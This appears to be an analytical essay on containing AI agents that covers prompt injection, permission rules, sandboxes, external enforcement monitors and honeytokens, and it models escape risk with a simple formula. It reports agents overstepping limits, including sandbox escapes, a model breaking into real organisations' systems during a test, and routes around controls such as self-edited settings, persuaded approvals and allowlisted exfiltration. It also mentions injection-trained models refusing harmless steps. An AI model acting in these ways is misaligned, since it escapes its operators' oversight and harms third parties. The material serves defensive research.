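Instructions may always be a weak control on hijacked agents. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes a December 2025 warning from the NCSC. The agency compared prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but the NCSC thinks defenders may only ever be able to make prompt injection less likely or less harmful.

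The sandbox column varies least because an operating system blocks a connection the same way whether the agent is confused or hostile. The main difference is how hard the agent looks for a gap in the sandbox.

Better models may also move some of the risk from one row to another. Anthropic observes that less capable models are more likely to misread a situation, while more capable ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down. The same permission rules that worked well against an older model's mistakes can therefore become less effective after a model upgrade.

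None of the three controls fully protects the files an agent has to edit. A backup the agent can't reach protects them better.

### What a control needs to survive

The table follows from a general principle. A control holds against a misbehaving agent only if the agent cannot reach the control's rule, on/off switch or enforcement point, and has no permitted way to produce the forbidden effect.

The switch is anything that can turn the control off or grant an exception, including a person who clicks "approve". Something is within reach if the agent can change it or persuade whoever controls it, but being able to read a rule doesn't count as reach.

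Each part of this test corresponds to a known failure. An instruction fails because it relies on the model to enforce it. Permission rules fail when the agent can edit the settings file that holds them, as the three coding agents could in the mode that skips prompts. Claude Code's sandbox can fail because it can be switched off for a command, and a persuasive request may win approval to do that.

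The condition about permitted routes is the hardest to meet. When Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account, the address was on the allowlist, and the agent could not reach any other part of the control. The security company Pillar Security published a series of similar findings about coding agents in July 2026. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) explains that the agent never left the sandbox. It wrote a file in the shared workspace, which it was allowed to do, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on that file.

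A tool can also start doing new things after someone has approved it. Anthropic warns that the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time, so the user's original decision to trust it may no longer apply.

No operator can fully verify this condition, because that would require knowing everything a permitted route can do, and a useful agent needs at least one route to deliver its work. Defining the forbidden effect narrowly helps. An operator can enforce "customer records never leave this system" by keeping those records out of the sandbox, but no setting can enforce "do nothing harmful online" for an agent with open internet access.

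What an agent can reach also depends on its ability. OpenAI's package service was a narrow, controlled opening until agents found flaws in it. Operators therefore have to reassess a boundary when they put a more capable model behind it.

### An illustrative calculation

Controls that fail some of the time can still add up to useful protection. Suppose an operator runs *N* tasks, and in a share *p* of them the agent attempts to cross a limit. A check, such as a classifier, misses a share *m* of those attempts. In a share *g* of the cases that get past the check, the sandbox has a gap that the agent can use. Then:

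expected crossings = *N* × *p* × *m* × *g*

The numbers here are only illustrative. With *N* = 10,000, *p* = 0.30, *m* = 0.17 and *g* = 0.05, the formula gives about 26 crossings. If written rules lower *p* to 0.02, it gives about 2.

The two values of *p* are close to the newest Claude models' rates in Siren without and with written rules, and *m* is auto mode's miss rate for real overeager actions. The values of *N* and *g* are made up. Siren gave every agent a gap and a reason to use it, so 0.30 is probably far too high for ordinary work.

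An unreliable control can still be worth having. Written rules guarantee nothing in any particular task, but in this example they prevent about 24 of the 26 crossings. To get the same result by fixing sandboxes alone, the operator would have to cut the share of sandboxes with a usable gap from 5% to about 0.3%.

That benefit disappears with a deliberately misbehaving agent, because it tries in every task whatever the prompt says. With *p* = 1, the formula gives 85 crossings even if the agent tries only once per task. If it makes 50 independent tries, each with a 5% chance of finding a usable gap, the chance that at least one finds one is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^50, or about 0.92.

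That last figure leaves out the classifier. If each try must also get past a classifier that misses 17% of attempts, the chance of success per try falls to 0.85%, and the chance of at least one success in 50 tries falls to about 35%. If the operator ends the run at the first blocked attempt, that chance drops to about 1%, because the first try usually ends the run. Ending the run after a block can therefore reduce the risk more than a modest improvement in the classifier.

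But stopping at the first block would badly disrupt ordinary use. In Anthropic's March results, auto mode wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary calls. At that rate, a harmless session with 200 checked calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false block. The 17% is probably too low for an agent that is trying to deceive its checker, since it was measured without such an agent.

### Why the layers don't fail independently

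Multiplying results from separate tests assumes that the layers fail independently. The figure for 50 tries also assumes that the tries are independent. Neither assumption is safe, so the true risk can be higher or lower than the calculated figure.

It can be higher because one cause may defeat several layers. For example, the agent and the classifier may misread a vague request in the same way. Anthropic describes a similar danger that arises when one agent delegates work to another. If the main agent trusts a subagent's report more than a web page, an attacker's text that fools the subagent reaches the main agent with added credibility.

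Agents can also learn from each other's attempts, as OpenAI's did through the package service. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) points out that such runs share a memory, which a risk estimate for a single run leaves out. Once one agent has found a gap and told the others, the next one is almost certain to find it.

The risk can be lower because repeating an attempt doesn't create a gap. Suppose 5% of sandboxes have a usable gap and the rest have none. A deliberately misbehaving agent in a randomly chosen sandbox then has at most a 5% chance of getting out, however often it tries. The 92% applies only if each try has an independent chance of success. Real cases probably fall between these two, since a persistent agent can find gaps that a single attempt would miss.

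Dependence between tasks affects how crossings are distributed, even if it leaves the average unchanged. If all 10,000 tasks use one sandbox design with a 5% chance of having a gap, then with *p* at 0.30 there is a 95% chance of no crossings and a 5% chance of about 510, which still averages about 26. Anthropic's four incidents clustered in this way. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all of them occurred in one partner's misconfigured evaluations. A long record without crossings is therefore evidence about the current setup only, and one change to a shared configuration can expose every task at once.

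The formula also gives a harmless look inside a folder the same weight as the theft of a customer database. Anthropic separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do, and says better models and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood while wider access keeps increasing the possible damage. An operator could therefore see fewer crossings every year and still face greater risk.

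### Whether enforcement can move outside the model

Since nobody can guarantee a model's cooperation, some researchers would stop relying on it. Li and Zhao propose that the model should only suggest actions. An external monitor would check each action against the authority the user granted and the source of the instruction behind it, then permit the action, narrow it or refer it to a person. They go further than most by using this proposal to argue for removing defences from the model itself.

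They also argue that those defences can make agents worse at harmless tasks. In studies they cite, models trained to resist prompt injection failed at the first step of 47 to 77% of harmless multi-step tasks, compared with 3% for the model without that training. Some also refused harmless steps, which made the harness retry until the task timed out. The timeout rate rose from 13% to as much as 99%.

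These are good reasons to reject the training methods in those studies, but not to remove model-level defences in general, because recent Claude models have become much more resistant to injection and still complete long tasks. Removing what a model has learned about respecting boundaries would also raise *p*, so the external monitor would have to stop many more attempts.

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) sets four requirements for a fully external control. It must run in a separate process that the agent can't alter. It must sit on the only path to an action, so that the agent can't choose whether to consult it. If the control stops working, the agent must stop too. And it must keep a log that outsiders can verify, signed with a key that the control doesn't hold. The first two requirements closely match the test for whether a control survives. The other two cover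 what happens if the control breaks or an attacker takes it over.

Dobrin and Chmiel work at ARYA Labs, which built a control to this design. In their main test, a program they wrote to seek escapes attempted 1,000 changes to an AI system. The control refused all 704 that targeted the system's safety-critical core. They also have a computer-checked proof that the control's decision function refuses when something fails. This is good evidence that the control enforces its policy, but the test used a deterministic world model, not a language-model agent with an open-ended job. For such a job, deciding what the policy should permit is often harder than enforcing it.

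The main objection to external enforcement concerns the policy being enforced. Raftari argues that an agent may be able to reach a service without having permission to use it. In a cybersecurity test, an agent is allowed to attack a simulated target but not a real company, and the two attacks can look identical on the network.

In May 2026, during a test run by Irregular, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations. It guessed a password in one case and used credentials it had found in public repositories in the other two. Google said the model misidentified the sites as part of the test and stopped in all three cases, but only after gaining access. A sandbox with an open connection does not distinguish a login with a valid password from any other traffic. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about AISI's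 incident, in which agents could do more than anyone had authorised.

Raftari still recommends external controls, because a written statement of scope can't restrain a process until someone turns it into identities, routes and permissions that a machine can check. The recommended controls are limits that software can enforce, tests of the boundary before each run, and monitoring across runs.

An external control works when it can observe something that distinguishes permitted use from forbidden use. Anthropic's proxy for Claude Cowork can check the session token, which identifies the account, and Anthropic's git proxy can check the branch named in each request. No such marker distinguishes an honest message to a software maintainer from one sent under a false identity. Developers could probably express many more limits in terms of accounts, destinations and amounts than they do now. But limits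 on the purpose of an action need a judge that understands the task, whether that is the agent, a classifier or a person.

### Whether a sandbox is enough

A more basic doubt is whether a sandbox can contain a capable agent at all. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discussed this in a blog post on 30 September 2026, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, mainly to assess other people's arguments. Green (2026) begins with the escape of OpenAI's agents and adds that OpenAI had announced another pause in training the week before. An agent had used DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach a remote chatbot.

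Ordinary maintenance could have prevented some of these failures. OpenAI, for example, had left a publicly known kernel flaw unpatched for weeks. An experiment by the security company Trail of Bits is stronger evidence of a limit in sandboxing itself, because it tested virtual machines, which the NCSC treats as the minimum for isolation. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that GPT 5.6-Cyber succeeded often enough to remove all doubt. Trail of Bits concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many exposed parts to contain a model with such skills. Even a harmless feature such as a display gives the agent more to attack.

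This is a reason to use stripped-down virtual machines with a second barrier around them, since each feature removed is one less place for a flaw. Ordinary sandboxes can still help against mistaken agents, which aren't looking for flaws. The evidence from OpenAI and Trail of Bits is strong enough that no operator should rely on a single barrier against a skilled agent that is looking for them.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, place themselves between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, which disagree about what the 2026 incidents revealed. They write that the AI safety community has largely seen the incidents as a crisis of alignment, and expects alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. If agents do learn this, monitors that read their reasoning will become less useful, but a blocked network connection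 will work the same way because it doesn't depend on that reasoning.

### Defensive measures and their costs

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox is among the most effective measures. In Claude Cowork, the virtual machine receives only a limited token for each session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login. However, someone has to build and maintain a proxy for each service the agent uses, and the proxy may be the weakest part of the setup, as it was at Anthropic.

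When an agent needs some access to a service, an account with fewer permissions limits the damage it can do. Anthropic notes that operators can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to the live database. The read-only agent can find an error in a customer's record, but a person or another program has to correct it.

The agent also shouldn't be able to write to its own settings, or to files that programs outside the sandbox run automatically. This protects the written rules and closes the kind of route that Pillar Security reported. But build scripts and editor settings are a normal part of programming, so a coding agent that can't change them will sometimes leave work unfinished. Users also can't ask the agent to adjust its own permissions. Dobrin and Chmiel's design is stricter still, since adding a new enforcement route requires rebuilding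 and redeploying the control.

Removing every exception path, as in Claude Cowork's original design, protects the switch, but it also stops legitimate work whenever the designers failed to foresee a need, perhaps overnight when nobody is there to fix it. A control that blocks everything when it fails can also turn a small fault into an outage. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately cause an outage by overloading their control. For a payment system, an outage may be better than an unchecked action, but a team using an agent to draft documentation may reasonably choose otherwise.

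If the operator destroys the agent's environment after each task, anything an attacker or the agent left there is removed. Anthropic uses a throwaway environment like this for code that Claude runs in claude.ai. The agent then can't build on installed software or notes from an earlier session. Destroying the environment can't bring back data that has already left it, and the reset has to include shared services, such as the one that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

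Logs and alarms should be kept where the agent can't edit or silence them. They can't prevent the agent from crossing a boundary the first time, but they can make it possible to stop the run before the agent makes many more attempts. They also reduce privacy, because a log detailed enough to explain what an agent did may contain the user's files and messages.

Strong isolation makes live monitoring harder, so users who supervise by watching are less able to see when something is going wrong and interrupt the agent. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often.

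### Honeytokens

A honeytoken is a decoy, such as a fake password or key, that no legitimate task requires. Defenders have long detected intruders by watching for attempts to log in with one. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (3 December 2026) combines honeytokens with inference hooks, which inspect each prompt before it reaches the model. If an agent reads a decoy, the decoy's text normally becomes part of its next prompt. The hook detects the text and returns an error instead of passing the prompt on. An agent needs a new prompt for every step, so it can't avoid this check just by switching to another tool.

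*Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that different kinds of misbehaving agent all open resources nobody directed them to use, so the method doesn't depend on working out the agent's motive.

Anthropic tested honeytokens on records from Siren. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* that 1,294 of 1,753 sessions included an escape, and that a honeytoken would have blocked a later request in 1,209 of those, or 93%. The test replayed finished sessions, so it couldn't show how an agent would have reacted to the resulting error. The block comes only after the agent has left the sandbox and read the decoy, so it can't prevent harm done by the same command.

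Anthropic expects some agents to try to get around the error, especially when a subagent fails and the main agent doesn't know why. So by default, its tool repeats the decoy's text in the subagent's error message. If the main agent includes that message in its next prompt, the hook blocks the main agent too.

Scanning the prompts takes little computing power. The bigger drawback is the risk of stopping legitimate work. A harmless search of a whole disk could pick up a decoy, and an attacker who learned the decoy's text could insert it into an organisation's prompts, blocking them until someone replaced the decoy. Decoys also work only where they have been placed, so an agent that leaves through an unexpected gap may never come across one.
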